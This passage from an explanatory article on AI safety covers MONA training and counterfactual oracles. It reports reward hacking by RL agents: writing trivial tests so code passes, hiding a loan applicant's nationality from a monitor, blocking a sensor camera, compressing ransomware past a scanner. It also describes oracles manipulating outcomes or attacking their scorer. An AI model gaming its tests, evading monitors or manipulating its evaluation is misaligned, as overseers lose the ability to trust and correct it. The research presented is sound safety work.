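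$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards, which is how an agent learns to set up a trick in one step and get rewarded for it in another. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for setting up a trick only if the setup itself looks useful to the evaluator.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns money through a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner checks outgoing code. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code first so that the scanner misses it. If compressing and sending are separate steps, MONA gives the agent no reason to learn this, because compressing the code does not look useful to an evaluator who doesn't know its purpose. This holds even if the evaluator never thought of compression as a threat.

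Approval can also give an agent enough information to behave well over the long term. Suppose $r^A(s,a)$ is the expected total reward an expert would collect if they took over after action $a$. Then $r^I + r^A$ is the expected total reward of taking $a$ and letting the expert finish. An agent that picks the action with the highest total in every state does at least as well as the expert, by the policy improvement theorem. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. MONA can therefore produce an agent that is better than its evaluator at the task, although the theorem guarantees only one round of improvement.

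The argument that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking uses a causal influence diagram. In the diagram, no path runs from an action through later states or rewards to anything that the training of that action maximises, so the agent has no incentive to control those states or rewards. Hacking is still possible, because the first half of a hack may happen to look useful and the second half may then earn reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, but they could not prove that MONA excludes any particular class of hack.

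### Tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards influence earlier actions.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less observed reward but did better on hidden tests,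 and the result held across ten training runs per method.

The second setting was the loan task, with its ban on revealing nationality, but here the model that wrote the summary also used it to make the decision. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The MONA agent averaged roughly this much, and the ordinary agent averaged more. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

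Farquhar and colleagues describe the ordinary agent as evading a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. But in one experiment they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded such mentions, and the agent still hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The test is therefore better evidence about coordination between two steps than about what a model learns to hide from a monitor.

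In a further experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers predicted that ordinary training, unlike MONA, would teach the agents to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but went back to competitive bidding, just as they did under MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always find a multi-step hack, and when it doesn't, there is no such hack for MONA to prevent.

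### Blocking the camera

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid world about tampering with a sensor. The standard version is a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes, a hole in the bottom left corner, and a camera in the bottom right corner that points at the hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. But if the agent pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, the camera can no longer detect boxes falling in, so the agent can push both into the hole.

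The observed reward is 1 for each box, minus 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Delivering one box as intended therefore earns less than 1, while blocking the camera and delivering both earns at least 1.5. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so the hack's total intended reward is 0 before the step penalty.

The researchers simulated approval using the best policy for the intended reward. An action's approval was the value of continuing under that policy from the state the action led to. They then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward that count towards each action. At a horizon of 1, which is MONA, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone, but at longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

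Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less reliable at a horizon of 1, so it needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval, because random errors can favour the first steps of a hack.

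Harder versions of the grid had four translucent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent started hacking. A designer can use this only with caution, because outside a simulation nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes.

The researchers also trained neural networks on the task with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Averaged over ten runs each, ordinary training led to camera-blocking, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. When they started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent has already learned, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering it.

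### What MONA does not prevent

The evaluator in MONA scores the action the agent takes, unlike in decoupled approval. So although MONA blocks plans that influence the evaluator over several steps, it does not block influence within one step. If a single action can alter the evaluator before the score arrives, MONA reinforces it. The REALab agents that learned from approval without decoupling were trained in nearly the same way as MONA agents, and they still grabbed blocks close to their route.

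A developer can close this gap by having the evaluator score each action before it takes effect, or by drawing the query separately. Neither remedy helps when the action's own content earns the undeserved score. In the programming task, for example, the agent could read its own tests and write code that lists the expected answers. MONA does not discourage this because it takes only one step. Çağatan and Zhao reached a compatible conclusion, suggesting that standard changes to exploration and to how credit reaches earlier actions may not be enough to fix a faulty reward.

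### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that was already perfect at the intended task, and no real evaluator could supply such approval. In March 2026, Heath began testing approval from a learned model. Heath first reran the part of the original experiment that uses exact calculation instead of neural networks. Heath took the neural-network results from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so the first two rows of the table below are not an independent replication.

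Heath built learned approval from two simple classifiers, trained on examples of a time, a state and an action. One estimated the probability that the episode would end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in hacking. The approval score was the first probability minus the second. Heath varied the number of examples, the horizon, the length of training and the method of calibration, which adjusts the classifiers' outputs to make them closer to true probabilities. The last row of the table gives the best run.

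| Agent | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval did neither in about 88% of episodes. Its hacking rate of zero therefore means little, since an agent that can hardly push one box into a hole has few chances to push in two. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes, compared with roughly a million steps in the original experiment. Most configurations also had only one training run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back, but these results don't show which.

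The classifiers also change what the experiment tests. Training the second one requires labelled examples of hacking, so the approval score directly penalises a known hack. MONA is attractive mainly because it can work with an evaluator who does not know about the hack. A more informative experiment would train the approval model only on judgements of how useful each action looks, and train the agent for as long as Farquhar and colleagues did.

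### When approval depends on outcomes

Evaluators could predict better if they saw more of what actually happens, but this can bring the original problem back. If the evaluator waits until the end of the episode and sets the approval of each action to the sum of the rewards that followed it, then $r^I + r^A$ is the full return that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options between the extremes roughly from safest to least safe.

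| How the evaluator arrives at the approval | What the agent can learn to exploit |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Very little, but only actions that help the evaluator's own plan earn approval |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Errors in the evaluator's judgement of single actions |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor expects to pay off |
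| Finishes the task themselves and looks at the result | Ways to nudge the evaluator into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Any hack that ordinary training would find |

The main experiments with language models used the second method. In the third method, a skilled predictor can cause a problem. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice a nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the evaluator would then approve the summary without knowing why.

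There is little evidence for this ranking. The main direct test is the loan experiment in which a frozen model completed the task and hiding the nationality was again rewarded. Heath's experiments did not cover the last three rows of the table. The claim that safety falls steadily from one row to the next remains a conjecture.

Liang and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their shopping assistant, which improved when evaluators saw simulated outcomes. They argue that the assistant cannot distort a simulated outcome if the model producing the simulation does not depend on what the assistant said. Farquhar and colleagues reply that showing outcomes to evaluators invites multi-step hacking, and they recommend combining predictions with better oversight of single steps.

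Whether the outcome is a good measure of success explains much of the disagreement. In the shopping task, the simulated outcome showed whether the product met the customer's needs, which was the researchers' goal for the assistant. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded decisions based on nationality, which the researchers did not want. The case for withholding outcomes is strongest when the evaluator cannot tell a good outcome from one that only looks good. Otherwise, outcomes are useful feedback.

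### Choosing the size of an action

A designer has to decide how much the agent does between scores. Farquhar and colleagues recommend scoring the largest unit of action that the evaluator can judge accurately. The unit must also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. For a very capable agent, that limit could be tight and hard to determine.

Very small actions are hard to judge for a different reason. Uesato and colleagues note that people can more naturally judge a robot's choice of destination than its individual motor commands. But scoring before execution or using decoupling is more important for larger actions, because myopic training does not stop a single action from influencing its own evaluation.

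Evaluators can also get help. The agent can explain why it proposes an action, although this gives it another opportunity to persuade them. When training does not happen in real time, a developer can use slower methods, such as commissioning a research team to assess important actions. Other AI systems can criticise the proposal, as in the debate experiment of Kenton and colleagues. All of these are compatible with MONA as long as the helpers predict the action's consequences rather than observe them.

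Even with help, an evaluator will sometimes fail to see that an action is good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An evaluator who had to score the move in advance would probably have rejected it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go, rejecting the move would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be faulty, a strange action that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and withholding approval prevents the agent from learning either.

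In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged this drawback too great for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer does not trust the monitor to catch them all.

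## Building a counterfactual oracle

Farquhar and colleagues advise against showing outcomes to the evaluator, but a developer cannot follow this advice when the task is to forecast those outcomes. For example, the developer has to look at next week's share price to score a prediction of it. AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. If people act on an oracle's prediction, the prediction can change the outcome and so influence its own score. A counterfactual oracle avoids this because the developer rewards it only when nobody reads its answer.

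### How accuracy can reward self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose a widely trusted oracle predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Everitt and colleagues point out that the prediction may be self-fulfilling, because announcing it may drive the company into bankruptcy. The oracle would then be scored as fully accurate. Announcing a prediction can also make it false. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a share price forecast that would have been right if traders had not heard it and acted on it. Training an oracle for accuracy therefore rewards predictions that remain true once people know them.

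It may also gain by making the future more predictable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that announces a probability $p$ that a certain bank will suffer a bank run. Readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

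The announcement is accurate if $f(p) = p$, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper penalises the AI by the squared difference between $p$ and the outcome, counting a bank run as 1 and no bank run as 0. The expected penalty is 0.09 for announcing 10% or 90%, but 0.24 for announcing 60%, which is just as accurate but leaves the outcome less certain. The lowest penalty, 0.054, comes from announcing that a bank run is certain, which raises the actual probability to 94.6%. The AI would get its best score by exaggerating the danger and causing a bank run that might otherwise have been unlikely.

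Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Forecasters often use proper scoring rules, which reward honest predictions as long as the predictions cannot influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where exactly one announcement is accurate but a different one scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring announcement is almost never accurate if it gives every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Chan (2022) likewise found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

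### The protocol

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) design the counterfactual oracle under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, after which it could obtain the highest possible reward. If the developer always shut it down before anyone read its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating people, but also nothing by answering correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore add occasional random events called erasures, in which the system hides the answer from people and uses it only for scoring.

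1. A user asks for the value of some measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer $o$, which the system records without showing it to anyone.
3. The system draws the erasure event $E$, which has a small probability $\varepsilon$.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and the episode ends. Only then can people read the answer.
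5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated program waits for the outcome, takes its value $f$ from a source chosen in advance, and gives the oracle a reward of $S(f, o)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The episode then ends.

The reward is therefore $R = I_E\, S(F, o)$, where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gains nothing by giving a manipulative answer, because the reward is fixed at 0 if people read the answer, and nobody reads it if the reward depends on the outcome. *Understanding Agent Incentives* describes this with causal influence diagrams. When people read the answer, no arrow leads into the reward, because the reward is constant. When the program scores the answer, no arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world, so the oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

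The oracle must not be able to predict the draw. If it could, it would need to answer well only when it expected an erasure, and training would not constrain the answers people read. The draw should also be independent of everything else that affects the outcome. If operators erased answers only on quiet trading days, the oracle would be trained only on what happens on those days.

Because nobody reads the answers that earn rewards, the design does not need to limit their length. A user can ask several questions at once, and the oracle's reward after an erasure is the sum of its scores. But the program must be able to score every answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the program receives the result.

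### Why the best answer is the expected value under erasure

For a numerical answer, a scoring rule $S(F, o)$ is proper if its expected value is highest when $o$ equals $\mathbb{E}[F]$, the expected value of $F$. For a list of probabilities, the rule is proper if no other list has a higher expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other list has a lower one. One strictly proper rule is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Developers commonly train language models to minimize the negative of this score, called cross-entropy loss.

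Any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$ gives a proper rule for numerical answers:

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\, g'(o).$$

To see why, let $\mu = \mathbb{E}[F]$. The expected score is $g(o) + (\mu - o)\,g'(o)$, which is the height at $\mu$ of the tangent to $g$ at $o$. Because $g$ is strictly convex, this tangent lies below its graph everywhere except at $o$. The expected score is therefore at most $g(\mu)$, and equals it only if $o = \mu$. Choosing $g(o) = o^2$ gives $2Fo - o^2$. This differs from the usual rule $-(F-o)^2$ only by the term $F^2$, which does not affect which $o$ is best if the oracle cannot influence $F$.

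A simpler reward can change which answer is best. *Understanding Agent Incentives* describes an oracle that gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a profit has a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 10, the oracle's best answer is 0, the most likely value, even though the expected value is 4.

For any answer $o$, the expected reward of a counterfactual oracle is

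$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = P(E \mid o)\; \mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E, o] = \varepsilon\; \mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E].$$

The second equality uses independence from the answer twice. The draw does not depend on the answer, so $P(E \mid o) = \varepsilon$. And nobody reads an erased answer, so after an erasure $F$ has the same distribution whatever the answer was. Since $\varepsilon$ is a constant and $S$ is proper, the best answer is

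$$o^* = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E],$$

the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer.

If the answer could influence the draw, the oracle might increase its reward by avoiding erasure. Under squared error, for example, a published answer receives a reward of 0, while an imperfect scored answer receives less than 0. If an erased answer could still influence $F$, for instance because people consulted a second oracle or the scoring program was insecure, self-fulfilling answers could again increase the oracle's reward.

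Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to ask which value of $X$ is most likely and how likely it is. The oracle answers with a value $x$ and a probability $o$. If its answer is erased, it receives the score $S_g(I_{X=x}, o)$, where $I_{X=x}$ is 1 if $X$ turns out to be $x$ and 0 otherwise. For any $x$, the best $o$ is the true probability of $x$ under erasure, and the expected score is then $g(o)$. If $g$ is increasing, the oracle does best by choosing the most likely value.

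### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number $i$ makes a profit of $u = 26 - i$. A published prediction influences investors and customers, so it is partly self-fulfilling. Publishing the prediction $o$ changes the company's profit to $0.7u + 0.6o$. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input identified the company, and it learned only from erased answers.

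Take the company with an unannounced profit of 6. Its profit after an announcement is $4.2 + 0.6o$.

| Prediction | Profit if published | Squared error if published | Squared error if erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.17 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 |

The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. Training moves each prediction towards $u$, and publishing $u$ produces a profit of $1.3u$, so an error of $0.3u$, or 1.8 for this company, remains however long training continues. If users ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error on published answers settles at about 19. The oracle has learned its task perfectly, but Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world for someone who has just read it.

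Publishing 7.8 instead would not remove the error, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. The only prediction that remains accurate after publication is 10.5, the solution of $o = 4.2 + 0.6o$. An oracle could reach this value without planning to influence the company. If a developer repeatedly retrained it on the profit that followed its last published prediction, its predictions would rise from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and approach 10.5.

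The example also shows that two scoring rules can agree under erasure and still reward very different published predictions. With $-(F-o)^2$, the best published prediction is 10.5. With $2Fo - o^2$, the score is $2o(4.2 + 0.6o) - o^2 = 8.4o + 0.2o^2$, which keeps growing as the prediction rises, so the oracle would gain by announcing the highest profit it could. The rules differ only by the term $F^2$, which the prediction cannot influence under erasure but does influence when it is published.

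The experiment illustrates what a counterfactual oracle learns to predict. It provides little evidence about resistance to manipulation, because the network could only output a number for each company and its training data never depended on that number. The experiment also included no comparison with a network trained on published answers.

### Choosing the erasure rate

Each erasure provides a training example but leaves the user without an answer, so lowering the erasure rate gives users more answers and slows the oracle's learning.

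| Erasure rate | Questions needed for 1,000 scored answers | Usable answers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99,000 |

Early usable answers may be poor because the oracle has had little training. Scores also arrive only once the outcomes are known, so an oracle that makes three-month forecasts waits at least three months for its first score.

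A simple model gives a rough idea of the best rate. Suppose that going without an answer costs the user $V$, and that errors in a usable answer cost $k/n$ on average once the oracle has learned from $n$ scored answers. With $N$ questions, the erasures cost $\varepsilon N V$. If $\varepsilon$ is small and most of the scored answers come early, the errors cost about $N \cdot k/(\varepsilon N) = k/\varepsilon$. The total is lowest at

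$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k}{NV}}.$$

If $k$ and $V$ are equal, the best rate is 1% for 10,000 questions and 0.1% for a million. With a hundred times as many questions, the best number of erasures is only ten times as large. The model treats all questions as equally important, but in practice leaving some unanswered would do much more harm than leaving others. If those questions were exempt from erasure, the oracle would get no training on them, and its answers to them would depend on how well it generalises.

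The zero reward for a published answer contains no information about the answer's quality. If the learning algorithm averages these zeros with the real scores, the difference in average reward between good and bad answers is multiplied by $\varepsilon$. A developer can avoid this by skipping the training step after a published answer, and the same answer will still be best.

### The design as supervised learning

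In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), AI safety researcher Wei Dai explains the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a developer gives the system inputs with the correct outputs, called labels, and adjusts the system to reduce its error. In a counterfactual oracle, the question is the input and the recorded outcome is the label. An erasure means the system has selected the current question for training.

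Supervised learning is more efficient here than reinforcement learning, in which the oracle would have to try various answers to find out which ones score well. If the oracle answers 4 and the outcome is 6, this one example gives the supervised algorithm both the direction and the size of the error.

Dai identifies three essential features. The first is independent labelling. The system must isolate the oracle's answer until it computes the error, so that the answer cannot affect the label, but the people or programs that produce the label may see the question. The second is online learning, which means that training continues while the oracle is in use. This lets the oracle adapt when the world changes, although Dai warns that it might perform badly, possibly even dangerously, while it is adapting. The third is the random selection of training episodes.

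Paul Christiano explained the benefit of random selection in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital. Developers usually collect training data before they deploy a system, and the questions it receives in use may differ from those in the training data. If the system instead chooses questions for training at random, after the oracle has answered them, the scored answers are a random sample of all answers. As long as the oracle cannot predict which questions will be chosen, it cannot behave differently on them. Christiano expects less demanding methods to be enough in most cases, but finds it reassuring that a robust one exists.

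A random sample can still miss rare errors. If 1% of answers are badly wrong, a sample of 300 scored answers has about a 5% chance of missing them all. If 0.01% are badly wrong, the chance is about 97%. The guarantee also covers only the answers, not what happens when people read them. In the company example, a prediction of 6 passes every test, although publishing it changes the profit to 7.8.

Training must also treat each question as a separate episode, or the oracle could gain by using a published answer to make later questions easier. Commenting on Dai's essay, the forum user Ofer described an algorithm that keeps a model unchanged after each success and randomises its parameters after each failure. This algorithm uses only the result of the current episode, but over time it favours models that make success more likely in future episodes. Christiano replied that most algorithms in use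 are known to optimise each episode separately, at least approximately. Ofer agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

Even the right training procedure may not produce the intended model. Dai notes that a model that tries to predict the outcome and one that tries to minimise its recorded error would behave identically until the second found a way to tamper with the scoring. Before then, developers could not tell from good scores which of the two they had trained.

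Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, had already shown that the design does not need a reward function. In this version, the oracle predicts the next observation $y$ from a history $h$ of earlier observations and predictions. When the system erases a prediction, it adds a marker $e$ to the history, and the oracle always predicts as if $e$ were present. The required independence is

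$$P(y \mid h, e, p) = P(y \mid h, e, p') \quad \text{for all predictions } p \text{ and } p'.$$

Armstrong suggests comparing the oracle's predictions with and without the marker to estimate how much an announcement could influence the outcome. For the company with an unannounced profit of 6, an oracle that had learned the effect of announcements would predict 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it. Users could treat a large gap as a warning that publishing the prediction would affect the outcome.

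### Predicting an overseer's judgement

Before Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, Christiano had applied the same idea to supervising autonomous systems, calling it a human in the counterfactual loop. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement about a decision, it proceeds as follows.

1. The system predicts what the overseer would say if asked.
2. It draws a random event with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
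3. If the event occurs, the system sends the details of the decision to the overseer, whose judgement becomes training data for the predictor.
4. Whether or not the event occurs, the system uses the predicted judgement to make its decision.

The quantity $F$ is now the overseer's judgement, and being selected for review plays the role of erasure. The system does not have to wait for the overseer, who can take as long as necessary, even if the decision has already taken effect. The overseer could be a group of people. If 0.001% of decisions were selected for review, machines that together make a million decisions a day would need about ten judgements a day, whereas approving every decision in advance would require a million.

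With so few examples, the predictor would also have to learn about the overseer from other information. Someone who has heard the overseer say "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the overseer would object to dropping them. Christiano expects weaker systems to need more frequent reviews, although many machines could share the resulting data.

The judgements must also be independent of the predictions. If overseers saw the predicted judgement first, they might simply agree with it. They should also see only what was known before the decision, because judging the decision by its results would make approval depend on outcomes, as in the riskier variants of MONA.

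The counterfactual answer suits this use because the developer wants to know what the overseer would say without being influenced by the system. It would not suit a shareholder, who wants to know what the company's profit will be after the prediction appears. The remaining errors come from either the predictor or the overseer's judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a summary of a $50,000 grant to Christiano, lists both as problems to study. The system must not cause harm by predicting the overseer incorrectly, and the overseer needs a way to judge matters too complex for an unaided person.

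### Erasure in the world or only in a model

Everitt and colleagues represent the counterfactual oracle with a twin diagram, a causal influence diagram that contains two copies of the world. The copies are the same except that people read the oracle's answer only in the actual one. The reward depends on how well the answer matches the counterfactual copy. The answer influences the actual world, but no path runs from the actual world to the reward or from the answer to the counterfactual world. The oracle therefore has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

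The twin diagram defines what the oracle should optimise on every question, but not how to calculate the reward. Once people have read an answer, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had not. Randomly erasing some answers before anyone reads them solves this, because the counterfactual then actually happens and can be used to calculate the reward.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model. The oracle interacts with real users and collects data in the "learning world", then chooses its answers using this artificial model, the "planning world".

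1. The oracle records what happens after each answer it displays, and learns a model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the displayed answer.
2. For each new question, it uses this model to construct a planning world in which people always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle answers.
3. It chooses the answer that best describes the outcome in the planning world.
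4. It displays this answer to the real users.

With this design, every user can get an answer, but the model has to predict how people respond to a blank screen from data that contain only their responses to answers. In the company example, an oracle that has published various predictions could learn that profit equals $4.2 + 0.6o$. This formula doesn't give the profit when nothing is published. Setting $o$ to 0 gives 4.2, the profit after a published prediction of 0, whereas the profit after a blank screen is 6.

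Holtman notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures solve this problem and interprets them as a form of exploration. A more sophisticated learning system might instead use occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they learn as little about the current question from that answer as from a blank screen. For example, if users have asked only about the first company, the system can learn from the second company's profit what that company earns without an announcement.

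This works only if the answer to one question does not affect the outcomes of others. For instance, a prediction that one bank will fail could cause customers to withdraw their money from every bank. Even in Holtman's design, a developer could use a few real erasures to check the model's predictions about the blank screen.

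## Keeping the scored episodes free of influence

The proof for the counterfactual oracle assumes that an erased answer affects neither the outcome nor the score. Hiding the answer from users may not ensure this, because people may get nearly the same answer elsewhere, the answer may contain an attack on the program that scores it, or the erasure may change what people do.

| Leak | Main remedy | Who has to act |
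|---|---|---|
| Users ask again after an erasure | Refuse related questions until the outcome is known | The operator |
| Other organisations publish their own oracles' forecasts | Share one random draw | All the organisations |
| The answer attacks the scoring program | Accept only answers that simple arithmetic can score | The operator |
| A hostile party controls the recorded outcome | Protect the source and forecast only a short time ahead | The operator, in part |
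| People react to the missing answer | Make missing answers routine or hard to notice | The operator, in part |
| A disaster prevents scoring | Keep copies elsewhere | The operator, unless the disaster ends the project |

The evidence for these leaks consists of arguments and worked examples. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment with several interacting counterfactual oracles, or with one that could attack its own scorer.

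### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users from asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the events that the system erases the first and second oracle's answers. Users want to know $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1, E_2]$, the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. But if they ask the second oracle whenever the first answer is erased, the first oracle learns to predict $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1]$, the expected outcome when people have usually read the second answer.

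Take the company that earns 6 if nobody publishes a forecast and $4.2 + 0.6o$ after a published forecast of $o$. Suppose that in a share $r$ of the scored episodes, people get the same forecast by another route. The oracle then trains on an average profit of $6(1-r) + r(4.2 + 0.6o)$, and its forecast settles where it equals this average:

$$o = \frac{6 - 1.8r}{1 - 0.6r}.$$

| Scored episodes with a leak | 0% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
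|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the oracle learns | 6 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 10.5 |

An occasional leak does little harm here, but if people always get the forecast anyway, the oracle learns the self-fulfilling value of 10.5.

Asking the same oracle again has the same effect. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen in practice, because operators will want answers to all their questions and may rephrase those whose answers are withheld. An operator who blocks a question about a company's profit might still let the oracle answer one about its share price. Operators can guard against this by using a single draw for related questions, so that the answers are withheld together, but someone has to decide which questions are related.

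In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. Commenters on the announcement, *Contest*, proposed a stricter rule. If the system erases a forecast about the next $N$ days, the operator stops using oracles for $N$ days and compensates customers through "erasure insurance". The amount of downtime depends on how often erasures happen. If the oracle made ten 30-day forecasts a day, each with a separate 1% chance of erasure, an erasure would occur about every ten days and the service would run only about a quarter of the time. If a single 1% draw each day decided whether to erase all ten, the service would run about three quarters of the time.

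The oracle's influence on its own score is harder to remove if the person who supplies the correct answer also needs the oracle's help. One entry in the contest proposed training an oracle to predict a person's answer to a question, while letting that person ask the oracle subquestions. A commenter noted that the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument for repeating that same argument. If the person complied, the prediction would be perfect. Erasing the answers to the subquestions as well would prevent this, but people would then have to answer every question themselves. If each question led to three subquestions, five levels down, scoring one prediction would require 364 answers.

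### Other organisations' oracles

Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's. The two predictions are stable only if they are self-fulfilling.

In the company example, suppose two organisations each independently erase 1% of their forecasts, and investors react to whichever forecast they can read. When one organisation scores an erased forecast, investors can still read the other's 99% of the time, so both oracles settle at about 10.4. Neither oracle can influence its own score within an episode, but influence builds up over repeated training because each learns from outcomes that the other's forecasts have affected. If two newspapers used the same erasure scheme in the bank-run example, and both oracles started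 above 60%, their forecasts would drift towards 90% and make a bank run likely, even though neither oracle was ever rewarded for causing one.

The organisations could prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that they all hide their forecasts on the same question. If each organisation instead erased 1% of its answers independently, two organisations would both erase their answers once in 10,000 questions, and three once in a million. A shared draw at the same rate gives every oracle a usable score once in 100 questions. The organisations would have to agree on what counts as the same question, and keep all their forecasts on it hidden until the outcome is known.

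A shared draw also needs everyone to take part. If an outsider keeps publishing, the other oracles will learn to predict a world that contains the outsider's forecasts. This is harmless if those forecasts are independent of theirs, since the forecasts are then just another fact about the market. But if the outsider learns from the oracles' published answers, those answers can again influence the outcomes the oracles are scored on. Rubi and Johannes add that there is no clear line between oracles and other forecasting systems, and that people can start self-fulfilling predictions without a machine.

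Changing the hypothetical world that the oracle makes predictions about might avoid the need for cooperation. For example, the oracle could predict what would happen if it did not exist. Rubi and Johannes object that people in that world would want to build a replacement, which would make the same kind of prediction, and so on until the chain reached a self-fulfilling answer. A world where nobody can build an oracle has no such chain, but a developer cannot create that world by hiding answers, so there are no outcomes from it to train on. Rubi and Johannes suggest imagining that a simpler oracle with a fixed forecast replaces the real one. If it always forecast a profit of 5, the company would earn 7.2, and the real oracle would learn to predict 7.2. A developer could create this situation by publishing the fixed forecast whenever the system erases the real one.

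### Attacks on the scorer

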